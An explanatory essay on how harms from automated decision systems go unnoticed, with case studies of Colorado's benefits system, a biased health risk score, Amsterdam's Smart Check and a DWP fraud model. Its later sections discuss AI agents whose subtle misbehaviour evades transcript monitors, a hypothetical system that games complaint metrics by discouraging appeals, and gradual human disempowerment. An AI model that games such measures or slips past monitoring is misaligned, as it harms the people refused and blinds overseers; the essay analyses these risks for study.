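# How harm becomes invisible when decisions are delegated to automated systems at scale

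## What has to exist for a harm to be noticed

Governments, banks and online platforms make very large numbers of decisions about individual people, such as who gets a benefit, who gets a loan and whose post stays up. Many now hand some or all of that work to an automated decision system, software that makes or largely determines such decisions. A fault in the software can hurt thousands of people in the same way for years before anyone recognises a pattern. Detection lag is the time between the first harmful act and its recognition by someone able to stop it.

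The software can be very simple. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making Better Practice Guide* (2025), which advises Australian government agencies, covers everything from a program that calculates a payment using a formula in legislation to machine learning, where a program derives its own rules from data. The software also doesn't have to issue the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that only give an officer a score or a summary. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), an article on European data protection law, points out that systems for credit scoring or criminal risk assessment are rarely fully automated, but the human's part in them is often nominal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review backed by 29 governments, calls people's tendency to rely on such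 systems without enough scrutiny automation bias.

### From a caseload to a million decisions

According to the textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, large institutions seldom leave an important decision to one person. Because individual officials are inconsistent and hard to read, institutions require written rules, stated reasons and a chance to appeal. Software that replaces the officials can remove those protections too. The chapter therefore rejects comparing the software with a single human mind, even though human minds are also opaque and biased.

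An institution can automate decisions in several ways. Programmers may translate an existing rulebook into code, and where the rulebook is vague they end up making policy themselves. They may train a model to reproduce judgements people made in the past, such as essay grades. Or they may use software to search old data for patterns that predict an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay, and build new rules from those patterns.

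In the United States, administrative law judges hear appeals from people refused disability benefits by the Social Security Administration (SSA). According to *Social Security Disability* (2021), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, the SSA has expected each judge to issue 500 to 700 decisions or dismissals a year since 2007. A judge who decides 600 cases and gets 1% of them wrong harms six people. The SSA would need about 1,400 to 2,000 judges to reach a million decisions a year, and their mistakes would differ because each judge has different blind spots. A program deciding those million cases would give the same wrong result to everyone whose case met the faulty condition, which is why the Commonwealth Ombudsman tells agencies to plan for large-scale error before they switch a system on.

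Auditors can also compare judges with one another. The SSA Office of the Inspector General (2017) reports that in fiscal year 2010, individual judges allowed benefits in anywhere from 8.6% to 99.7% of their cases. Differences in the cases may explain some of that gap, but a spread so wide gives auditors a reason to look, and the inspectors did follow up on 24 judges. If one program decides every case, auditors have no other allowance rate to compare with its own.

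### Ten thousand separate letters

Suppose a welfare agency's program decides a million claims a year and wrongly refuses 1% of them, or 10,000 people who qualify. Each person gets a letter that gives their own income, the rule and the result, but doesn't mention the other 9,999. If one in twenty contests the decision, the agency receives 500 complaints, or about two per working day, probably in different offices. A clerk who looks into one complaint finds a mistake in one file and corrects it.

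The 1% here is an error rate, a proportion of decisions. The 10,000 is a count of people hurt. The two can move in opposite directions: if the agency halves the rate to 0.5% but triples the volume to three million claims, its accuracy has improved and it now hurts 15,000 people. An average can also hide where the errors fall. If all 10,000 wrong refusals land on the 50,000 claimants with irregular earnings, one in five of that group loses a benefit unjustly while the overall rate stays at a respectable-looking 1%. (The same arithmetic holds for a false positive, a case that a system wrongly flags, such as an honest claimant whom it marks as a fraud.)

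Official statistics do not always aim to count the people affected. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) reviews a set of benefit claims to estimate how much it pays wrongly. The main measure in DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system, Financial Year Ending (FYE) 2025* is the percentage of benefit spending that is overpaid or underpaid, which is also given in pounds. This is useful for auditing public money, but it does not show how many people were underpaid. A total underpayment of £10 million could be £10 from each of a million people or £10,000 from each of a thousand.

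Some harms are secret from the people who suffer them. Sylvia Lu's *Regulating Algorithmic Harms* (2025) gives the example of facial recognition, where someone whose face is scanned feels no inconvenience when the data is collected and may learn of it only after an identity theft. None of the 10,000 refusals is secret in this way. A person who is wrongly refused knows about it at once and may feel it badly, as did many people who received debt notices from Australia's Robodebt scheme, but cannot see the other cases.

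*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), a study of European non-discrimination law, argues that people who bring a claim may not know what rule a system applied to them or what it decided about others, and that without statistics on those decisions they will struggle to show that the system disadvantaged a protected group. LPE Project's *Coalitions of the Scammed* describes harmed consumers as potential allies who cannot see one another, and looks to class actions as one way to make them visible. Tiny individual harms pose a further difficulty. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, applies only to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. *Enslaving the Algorithm* observes that showing or withholding one advertisement may hardly affect a person's life, while thousands of such choices may affect a whole group. It is unclear whether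 the effect must be significant to the person or to society.

### Four requirements

Four things usually have to exist for someone to notice a harm of this sort: a record of the case, someone who must answer for it, a comparison with what would otherwise have happened, and a way for the person harmed to complain.

A case record stores the facts, reasons and steps that someone would need to reconstruct and check a decision later, not just the result. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to have their systems generate an audit trail automatically, to stop users from altering it, and to log changes to the system and to the legislation behind it. If programmers rewrite a rule in June, nobody can properly check a March decision without knowing what the rule was in March. Even an accurate record contains only the information its designers included fields for. *When is automated decision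 making legitimate?* describes an assessor for a state care programme who had to enter whether a person had any foot problems. The assessor entered none, because the person was an amputee. The entry was accurate, and anyone who audited the file against the form would have passed it.

There also has to be a person or office with a duty to explain the decision and the power to change it. The Ombudsman advises that a law authorising automated decisions should name the position with ultimate responsibility, such as the secretary of the department. Otherwise the institution risks diffusion of responsibility, in which a decision is spread over so many people and tools that no one is, or feels, answerable for it. Policy staff wrote the rule, a contractor coded it, another agency supplied the income data, and a call-centre worker reads out the result. Each of them did their own part correctly, or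 can believe they did. Lu treats weak accountability, which obstructs correction, and technical opacity, which obstructs detection, as separate conditions that let small harms grow. In practice the two are hard to separate, because an official who expects to answer for errors has a reason to look for them.

Identifying a harm requires a comparison because of what the word means. *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) reports that most scholars of algorithmic harm who define the word follow the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, for whom a harm is a setback to someone's interests that leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. A claim of harm therefore depends on what would have happened to the same person had the decision been different. The rulebook settles this for the welfare claimant but not for a rejected borrower, because nobody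 ever sees whether the borrower would have repaid.

Diberardino and colleagues also insist on Feinberg's distinction between a harm and a wrong, which is an injustice. A company that uses software to pick out an employee for a justified layoff harms the employee without wronging them. So distress among the people a system turns down does not prove that the system is broken. People can also adapt to bad treatment until they no longer feel it as a setback, so a lack of distress does not prove that the system works. The definition also has a known weakness. If a harmful decision happens to prevent a worse one, the comparison shows no harm.

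Complaints matter because the people affected know things that the institution doesn't. An applicant can tell a loan officer in person that the credit file contains a mistake, but an online form may have no field for that. Scientific American's *The Harm That Data Do* claims that algorithms which replace human discretion "eliminate corrective feedback from those affected". "Eliminate" is too strong where people can still appeal, but an appeal by itself corrects only one case, and somebody has to pool the complaints to reveal a pattern.

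Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, show how that could work by comparing a group's share of the complaints with its share of everyone subject to the system. Suppose claimants with irregular earnings make up 20% of all claimants but 35% of those who complain, which is 1.75 times their share of claimants. They may simply complain more readily. But if the analyst can assume that they file at most 1.25 times as many complaints per actual harm as the population does on average, their true rate of harm is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. On real data about mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects, the method identified groups that researchers already knew to be worse affected, using only a fraction of the data behind the original findings.

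Complaints alone cannot establish how readily a group complains. When complaints are compared across groups, a group that hardly ever complains will not stand out, however badly the system treats it. A fault that hurts every group equally won't show up in the comparison either.

People sometimes notice a harm even when one of the four is missing. Lu notes that users mostly couldn't perceive the effects of Meta's social media algorithms until whistleblowers came forward. But having a whistleblower is a matter of luck, and it usually takes someone who has seen the institution's own records.

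### AI agents and subtle misbehaviour

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps, with little or no human direction between steps. It might search the web, edit files, send messages or pass work to other agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, says agents differ from earlier generative AI because they act, directly affecting the systems they connect to. For example, an agent that handles a refund request may read the customer's message, look up the order, check the shop's policy, issue or refuse the refund and write the reply.

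An agent's equivalent of a case record is its transcript, which stores its messages, its tool calls (the commands it uses to operate other software) and, if the developer keeps it, its written reasoning. Agents produce far more transcripts than people can read, so developers often use a monitor, usually another AI model, to read them and flag suspicious ones for human review. A monitor's recall is the share of real problems it catches. If it flags 80 out of 100 bad transcripts, its recall is 80%.

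The monitor often looks for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour by an AI system that departs from what its developer or user intended. The term does not imply malice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines misalignment itself as a propensity, which is hard to detect in a single transcript because a standing tendency and a one-off slip can look identical there.

Misbehaviour can be subtle in that each instance looks acceptable alone and the harm shows only across many. Suppose a retailer's automated agents settle 200,000 disputed refund claims a year, all close enough that a fair-minded clerk could decide either way. The clerks who used to do this work approved 50% of them, and the agents approve 45%. If the claims are otherwise alike, 10,000 more customers a year are now refused a refund, yet every transcript contains a courteous, reasoned decision within the shop's policy.

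The number of people harmed is the same as in the welfare example, but the harm is harder to detect. In that example, an auditor could check each file against the rule and identify all 10,000 victims. Here the agents have refused 110,000 customers, and because every refusal is defensible, rereading the files cannot separate the 10,000 from the rest. The agents' lean shows only in a comparison with the clerks' old figures. That comparison works only if someone kept the figures, the mix of claims has not shifted since, and the gap is too large for chance to explain.

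Developers and governments have begun to ask for some of the four requirements for agents. A companion to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* sets out ten principles for managing agents' risks, including auditability, traceable identity and human oversight. These three correspond roughly to the record and the person who must answer. None of the ten gives the people affected a way to complain, although the main document calls for shared reporting of incidents. It is not obvious what the retailer's customers would report, since each of them got a polite refusal for a reason that may well have been right.

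## The view that automation hides harm

The oldest argument for this view is about government officials rather than computers. In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson described the diffusion of responsibility among officials as the problem of many hands, though he still thought people could judge each official by what that official had done and known. NEBHE's *A Tech Blame Game*, an article from a New England higher-education board, applies the problem to technology, where small steps can add up to a bad outcome without any individual being reckless.

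### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that accountability was eroding as institutions handed more of their work to computers. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum, restate the four barriers to accountability she described: many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability.

Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25*, a University of Texas teaching case, applies the barriers to a radiation-therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Many hands were certainly involved. The manufacturer let software do safety checks that hardware had done on earlier models, some of the code came from those models, and hospital operators had got used to clearing unexplained error messages. The overdoses might not have happened if any one of these factors had been absent, so each party could blame the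 others.

The barrier of bugs arises because programmers expect complex software to contain faults. If some errors are inevitable, it is easy to conclude that nobody is to blame for a particular one. Colorado once launched a rebuilt computer system to handle its food stamps and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Ten days later, according to StateScoop's *Colorado’s new benefits management system has glitches*, the state's technology office spoke of "some system slowness and errors", a phrase that identifies nobody as responsible. One mother could not enrol her daughter to get asthma medication.

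A clerk who tells a claimant that the computer turned her down is using the computer as a scapegoat. The clerk may be telling the truth, but the claimant has nobody to argue with. Sometimes the nearest human gets the blame instead and becomes what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone. According to an essay on AIhub, the same person also quietly prevents most failures, and the AI gets the credit. If so, a conscientious worker can make a faulty system look reliable.

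Ownership without liability is common among software companies, which sell programs but make customers click to accept terms disclaiming responsibility for what the programs do. Liability mostly concerns who has to pay compensation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that Nissenbaum has a broader concern, which is whether anyone has to answer for the result.

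These barriers affect detection indirectly, by weakening the incentive to look for errors. None of them hides a harm by itself, since a family can know exactly what happened to it and still be unable to hold anyone responsible.

### How discretion moves to the designers

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, add that the person who makes the real decision can become invisible. Their main example is the Dutch system of student grants. Officials once judged each student individually. They knew many of the students and sometimes phoned a dean to ask how one was doing. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for their own education.

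The department began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. Each step it automated forced it to standardise the step before. By the early 1980s officials mostly pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed, and after a new law in 1986 they only typed in the forms. A person assessed an application only if the student formally objected.

The discretion had moved to the system's designers, whose reading of a vague term now applied to every student. For example, they built one reading of the travel-expenses rules into the software, and an administrative court rejected it. Bovens and Zouridis call the transformation insidious because politicians approved the budgets and rule changes without ever openly debating whether they wanted the result.

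Automation can also exclude relevant facts from decisions. Dutch prosecutors could once reduce a speeding fine if the driver showed convincingly that a traffic sign had been missing. Under the automated system that replaced them, the law no longer allowed this reduction. At first, the penalty notices also omitted the collection agency's telephone number.

Still, Bovens and Zouridis support only part of the view. They think automation has made routine decisions almost perfectly lawful, since officials no longer look out of the window to see who came by car. They cite research in which decisions became legally better when software supported them fully. Most of the errors in that research occurred where the software gave incomplete support and officials relied on it too heavily. The old office was not transparent either, since a student who got less because she could sew might never have learned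 why.

### Colorado's nine hundred wrong rules

*Technological Due Process* (2008), by the law professor Danielle Citron, describes a case that supports this view. In September 2004 Colorado launched the Colorado Benefits Management System (CBMS) after piloting it for only twenty days in a few counties. State programmers translated benefits law into tables of rules, and a private company, EDS, built the software that applied them. By April 2007, according to Citron, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorised. Another denied it to pregnant women. A third gave food stamps to college students who didn't work the required twenty hours a week, and those students had no reason to complain about the error.

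Citron puts the number of wrong decisions and benefit calculations in the hundreds of thousands. One source for that total is a newspaper report of up to 11,000 errors a month. Over about 31 months, that maximum would total 341,000, so Citron's figure is plausible if the monthly number usually stayed above about 6,500. Other figures also suggest that errors were common. Colorado's error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5%. State auditors found at least one error in 72% of the food stamp applications they sampled.

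Such errors are hard to trace. In a hypothetical case, a sixty-year-old woman loses her flat, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the streets. Federal law counts her as homeless, which can entitle her to more food stamps. A worker enters her details and records whether she is a "beggar", a question that no federal or state policy called for. CBMS does not classify her as homeless. The worker may have entered a fact wrongly, or a programmer may have written a rule that excludes people who have stayed with relatives. American law provides a hearing for a mistake about one person's facts and public comment before an agency adopts a new rule, but the woman cannot tell which remedy she needs.

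The system kept no audit trail that could settle the question, and it could not list the people it had found ineligible. For two years, callers who rang the number the website gave for emergency help heard nine options, none of them for food stamps or Medicaid. One family received 71 conflicting notices about its Medicaid in six months. Eligibility workers reviewed the computer's results, but Citron argues that automation bias made their review worth little. Even a sceptical reviewer may be unable to keep pace with a system. Workers who spotted errors entered fictitious data to get around them, with the help of 5,943 pages of official workarounds. This may have helped individual claimants, but it left false information in the files.

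Yet the failure as a whole soon became public. The Denver press was reporting it within a month of the launch, and a class action against the state carries a 2004 case number. Individual faults lasted longer. A newspaper described the cancer patients' problem in May 2005, but programmers did not correct the rule until March 2007, so the delay was more in repair than in detection. Citron concedes that the failure came to light, but suggests that the invalid rules might well have stayed hidden if it had been less catastrophic. This is plausible, but the Colorado case does not prove it. Citron was also able to count the wrong rules because programmers logged their corrections in release notes, whereas nobody keeps such notes on a caseworker's misunderstandings.

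Nobody seems to have intended this. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), which looks back on such failures, attributes the erroneous rules more often to mistake or inattention than to intent. Colorado's taxpayers bore much of the cost. The state repaid the federal government $9.4 million for food stamp errors in 2008, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026). CBMS was still determining eligibility when the Colorado Center on Law and Policy published *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* in 2025. A 2026 Colorado law requires a redesign that replaces the existing technology by July 2028.

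Errors in newer systems may be harder to find and count. Ho, Martin and colleagues report in *Evaluation as Due Process* that one state agency claims its AI "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. If the claim is accurate, there may be no table in which a programmer could find and correct a faulty line.

### Pollution and blurred perception

Colorado had one system and one set of rules, but *Algorithmic Pollution* (Marjanovic, Cecez-Kecmanovic and Vidgen, 2021) examines harm that spreads across many systems. It defines algorithmic pollution as the unjustified, unfair, discriminatory and otherwise harmful effects of automated decisions on people, groups and society. It argues that the term is not a metaphor, because scholars and lawyers applied the word "pollution" to social harms long before it came to mean dirty air and water.

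Harm accumulates when one system's output becomes another's input. Employers' hiring software commonly uses credit scores, for instance, although the link between credit history and ability to work is dubious. Suppose a lender's error lowers a woman's score and an employer's program then ranks her below other applicants. The employer's program has worked as designed, and the lender never hears about the job. Marjanovic and colleagues call this networked harm and point out that legal remedies for individual harm do not fit it. They want a society-wide system for reporting harm, since no single authority could trace it.

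Their account explains how a harm could belong to nobody in particular, but it doesn't measure how much of this harm exists. The paper is theoretical and relies on other people's reports. Its definition is also so broad that it includes harms everyone can see, such as a wrongful arrest.

*Dynamics of Social Harms in an Algorithmic Context* (Malik, Viljanen and colleagues, 2022) comes from a branch of criminology that studies mass harms whether or not they are crimes. Such harms often have no single culprit or moment of injury, and people come to regard them as natural side effects of progress. The paper argues that algorithms make this worse by obscuring causes and effects. Its example is Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that used Facebook data to target voters in 2016. The company claimed to hold 5,000 data points on each of 230 million Americans, but one analyst estimated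 that its method was around 60% accurate and thought it had changed few votes, if any.

Malik and colleagues accept that the campaign's real effect is unclear. This makes it a poor test of this view, because a harm too unclear to detect would leave the same evidence as no harm at all. Their Michigan example is more useful. The state automated its unemployment insurance claims in October 2013, and an outside project took about two years to discover that the system was falsely accusing claimants of fraud on a large scale.

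### Getting what one can measure

*What Failure Looks Like* (2019), an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, applies this argument to advanced AI. It starts from the observation that some goals are much easier to measure than others. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than it can tell how much crime it prevented. Machine learning makes this difference matter more, because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep whichever ones improve the measured number. At first the real goal improves along with the number, but later the easiest way to improve the number may be to suppress reports of crime.

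Suppose a welfare agency trains an AI system to reduce complaints. The system tries thousands of wordings for its refusal letters and finds one that makes people give up. Complaints fall while the wrong refusals continue, so the agency loses a way to detect its mistakes. Other measures are incomplete from the start. A lender's default rate covers only people who received loans, so it can't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid, a problem known as selective labels.

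Christiano expects people to notice such failures for a while and to fix them with better measures and ad hoc rules. As the systems grow more complex, the repairs become too hard for unaided human reasoning and come to depend on the same kind of optimisation. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People's ability to see the harm depends largely on whether some measure can stay outside the process. An independent survey of refused claimants would expose the letters in the example, at least until the agency started training its system to do well on the survey.

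In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people's cooperation. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can withhold that cooperation. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people. Each replacement may make sense for the organisation that makes it, and organisations that hold back lose out to competitors. Changes in the economy, culture and government then reinforce one another until people can no longer steer any of them, even though no AI system has seized power. Voters and courts could resist, but Kulveit and colleagues expect their influence to weaken as well. Both essays are forecasts. Colorado's wrong rules show how a small part of the process might begin, but they are not evidence that the rest would follow.

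### What would count for or against the view

If these writers are right, harms from automated decisions should usually continue for a long time before anyone who could stop them notices. Outsiders such as journalists, legal-aid lawyers and academics should find most of them, because insiders lack the overview or the motive. Afterwards, it should be hard to find a person or office accountable for what happened, even if the institution pays. The view would be hard to defend if institutions' own checks regularly caught such errors within weeks and a named official then had to explain and correct them.

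Michigan fits the expectation of a long lag and an outside discovery. Colorado fits less well, since the trouble was public almost at once. But both harms were discovered, and harms that are still hidden can't be counted, so the known lags probably understate how long such harms stay hidden. A long lag also doesn't show that automation hid a harm unless human clerks would have noticed the same harm sooner.

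## The view that automation makes harm easier to find

Human officials can treat one group worse than another for years without anyone being able to prove it. If an investigator asks why they turned somebody down, they may lie or not know. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) starts from this difficulty. It accepts that software can discriminate, but argues that an investigator can learn more about how and why from software than from a person, as long as the institution has kept the right records.

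Their evidence about people comes from psychology. In one set of experiments, people were less likely to help a stranger when others were around, yet afterwards they persistently denied that the others had influenced them. A hiring manager who denies having considered an applicant's sex may also be sincere but mistaken. Statistics can help, but if a firm has filled a job only ten times in five years and twenty qualifications might plausibly have mattered, an analyst may never find two applicants similar enough to compare.

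### Rerunning a model

Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish two algorithms that people often treat as one. The screener scores an applicant from their details, and the trainer builds the screener from past cases. Someone has to choose which past cases the trainer uses, which facts about each person it considers and what outcome it predicts. A police force that trains its screener to predict arrest numbers will rank highly the applicants likely to make many arrests, and may pass over people who would be good at winning a neighbourhood's trust. Once people have made these choices, the screener follows more or less mechanically, so an investigator should look for discrimination in the choices. Reading the screener's code helps little, because in general nobody can tell what a program will do without running it.

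An investigator can easily take a rejected applicant's file, change "no diploma" to "diploma" and see whether the score crosses the threshold. No manager could reliably say whether a diploma would have changed a decision they made last year.

The investigator can also retrain the model. Suppose a data-entry firm's model predicts how many hours each applicant would work, and it shortlists 40% of the men and 30% of the women. The investigator retrains it on the same records to predict the amount of data entered instead, and the gap shrinks from ten percentage points to four. The other six came from the firm's choice of outcome, and the firm now has to explain why it chose to predict hours. If the investigator instead keeps the firm's outcome and a newly trained model predicts it far better than the firm's own, someone may have built the original badly on purpose.

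Testing an algorithm by changing one field at a time can miss discrimination. An algorithm that never receives an applicant's race may get much of the same information from the applicant's neighbourhood or school. An investigator who changed only the recorded race would then see no change in any score, even if the algorithm treated one group badly.

All of this requires the institution to store the training data, the trainer and the screener, and to let investigators experiment with them. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require this, and legal duties to keep logs would meet part of their request. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Systems that retrain constantly, such as those behind web search and online advertising, may leave no earlier version to examine. Selective labels also limit the method, because rerunning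 the system cannot show how well women would have done at a firm that has hardly ever hired any.

### A risk score that predicted cost

One of the four, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, also worked on an audit that shows what the method can do. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. The software calculated a risk score from a patient's insurance claims for the previous year, without using the patient's race. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

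The researchers had scores for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients between 2013 and 2015. They also had the patients' medical records, including blood tests and blood pressure readings, which the software didn't use, so they could compare each score with how ill the patient was. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection, replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

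The software was biased because the manufacturer had trained it to predict the next year's medical costs rather than illness. It predicted costs about equally well for both races. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But the health system spent on average $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so accurate cost predictions understated how ill Black patients were. When the researchers trained their own models on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group if the model predicted total cost and 26.7% if it predicted active chronic conditions.

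The usual checks would have missed this. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. The doctors also corrected little of it. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

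Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the work on its own data from about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new version of the algorithm that predicted a mixture of health and cost cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The researchers and the manufacturer then began working together, unpaid, on improvements for a future release. The 84% comes from that first experiment and doesn't measure what happened to patients afterwards. The manufacturer had the means to find the problem itself, since it already held the data that confirmed it.

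### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's city government looked for harm in its own system, a model called Smart Check that it began designing in 2019. The city hoped to investigate fewer welfare applicants and find errors in a larger share of those it investigated. Caseworkers normally decide which applications look suspicious enough to send to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. Smart Check would make that decision instead. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 facts about each applicant that excluded gender and nationality.

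Before putting its welfare fraud model, Smart Check, into use, Amsterdam ran it on about eleven months of recent applications and had staff reinvestigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which describes the investigative newsroom's re-analysis of the model, shows that in this test it was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality.

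Whether such a gap counts as unfair depends on the measure. The original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch ones. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 33.3% of the non-Dutch and 39.6% of the Dutch, so the Dutch fared worse on that measure. The city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Improving a model on one measure can easily make it worse on the other.

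Amsterdam also measured its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which Lighthouse produced with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, notes that institutions rarely compare a system with their staff in this way before deploying it. The case is good evidence for Kleinberg and colleagues' view, because the city examined its staff this way only while building software to replace part of their work. Anke van der Vliet, who sits on a council that represents benefit recipients, was less surprised by the finding, since she and her colleagues had always said that the existing process discriminated.

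To correct the model, the data scientists changed the weighting of its training data, giving less weight to past cases in which a non-Western applicant had needed investigating and more to the equivalent Western cases. On the test data, the gap between the two groups nearly vanished. But when the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023, the bias reversed. Smart Check was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other people. Chance may account for part of the reversal, since 1,600 applications is a small sample once divided by group and result. The model also sent more people to investigators than before and was no better than the caseworkers at choosing them.

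In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. This is close to the kind of case that should be rare if automation hides harm, because the city's own check caught the fault within months and a named official answered for it in public. The city then went back to its caseworkers, whose bias it had also documented. It has promised a report on that bias but postponed it several times.

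However, the city had never checked whether the model was also more likely to flag parents wrongly. Lighthouse Reports found that it was, and that the reweighting had made this worse. The city could no longer reproduce how it had divided its data for training and testing, so even a cooperative institution had failed to keep everything that Kleinberg and colleagues ask for. The public record is unreliable too. Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in a Dutch government register, was last changed in September 2025 and lists Smart Check as out of use, but it still describes the model as fairer than current practice on almost every sensitive characteristic.

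### Universal Credit advances

The DWP, Britain's benefits department, also checks its fraud model, but outsiders had to press it to publish the results. The model scores requests from new claimants for an advance while they wait for their first payment of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. It refers risky requests to a member of staff, who decides whether to pay. Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments* describes the department's 2021–22 accounts as the first confirmation that it was using machine learning to find fraud.

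In February 2024 DWP analysts compared how the model treated different groups. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that they found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, both in whom the model referred and in what staff then decided. Public Law Project had to use freedom of information law to obtain the analysis. A parliamentary committee also criticised the department for not doing enough to understand the effects of machine learning. The department promised to publish its analyses, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*.

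DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment published that July, covers the year to March 2025. The model referred claimants in some age groups more often than those aged 35 to 44, but staff confirmed a smaller share of those referrals. It also referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, while staff refused about the same share of each.

The nationality result raises the same measurement question as Amsterdam's. Suppose the model refers 10% of non-UK nationals and 5% of UK nationals, and staff refuse half of the referred requests in both groups. Referrals are then equally reliable for both groups, but the model has needlessly referred 5% of non-UK nationals and 2.5% of UK nationals, which is unfair by Amsterdam's chosen measure. The department treated the pattern as an inconsistency and said it would retrain the model, but concluded that there were "minimal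 concerns of discrimination" and kept using it. The IMA, a public body that monitors citizens' rights, looked into possible nationality discrimination and closed the matter in August 2026 without further action (*DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026).

One useful safeguard is that the department mixes randomly chosen requests in with the risky ones and doesn't tell staff which is which. This stops staff from simply deferring to the score and lets the department continually compare the model with random selection. By that comparison, the model is about three times better at finding fraud. But the assessment covers only age, one of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects, because too few of the claimants whom the model referred had answered the department's optional questions about the others. It therefore can't show whether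 the earlier disparities by disability and marital status have persisted.

Outsiders know even less. DWP withholds even the model's name and version from a transparency record also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model*. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, a report by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, states that the department went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret.

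UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records that in October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals staff had upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) gave no figures. It replied that it did not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", which may be accurate, since a member of staff is involved between the model's output and the investigation. Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing another AI model to pick existing Universal Credit claims for review. The department says that staff will make all the decisions, but the model would still need auditing, because a claimant whom it selects unfairly still has to go through the review.

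### Access and the choice to look

This evidence is limited because it comes from systems that someone had access to and chose to examine, and often nobody does. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias. Journalists could study Rotterdam's model closely partly because the city had agreed to share the outline of its algorithm and accidentally sent the training data as well, according to Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023).

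The objection refutes any claim that automation reveals harm by itself, but Kleinberg and colleagues made their claim conditional on stored records and open inspection. That condition is hard to meet. It also means we can't use their view to predict how often institutions will find harm, only how much they could find if they tried.

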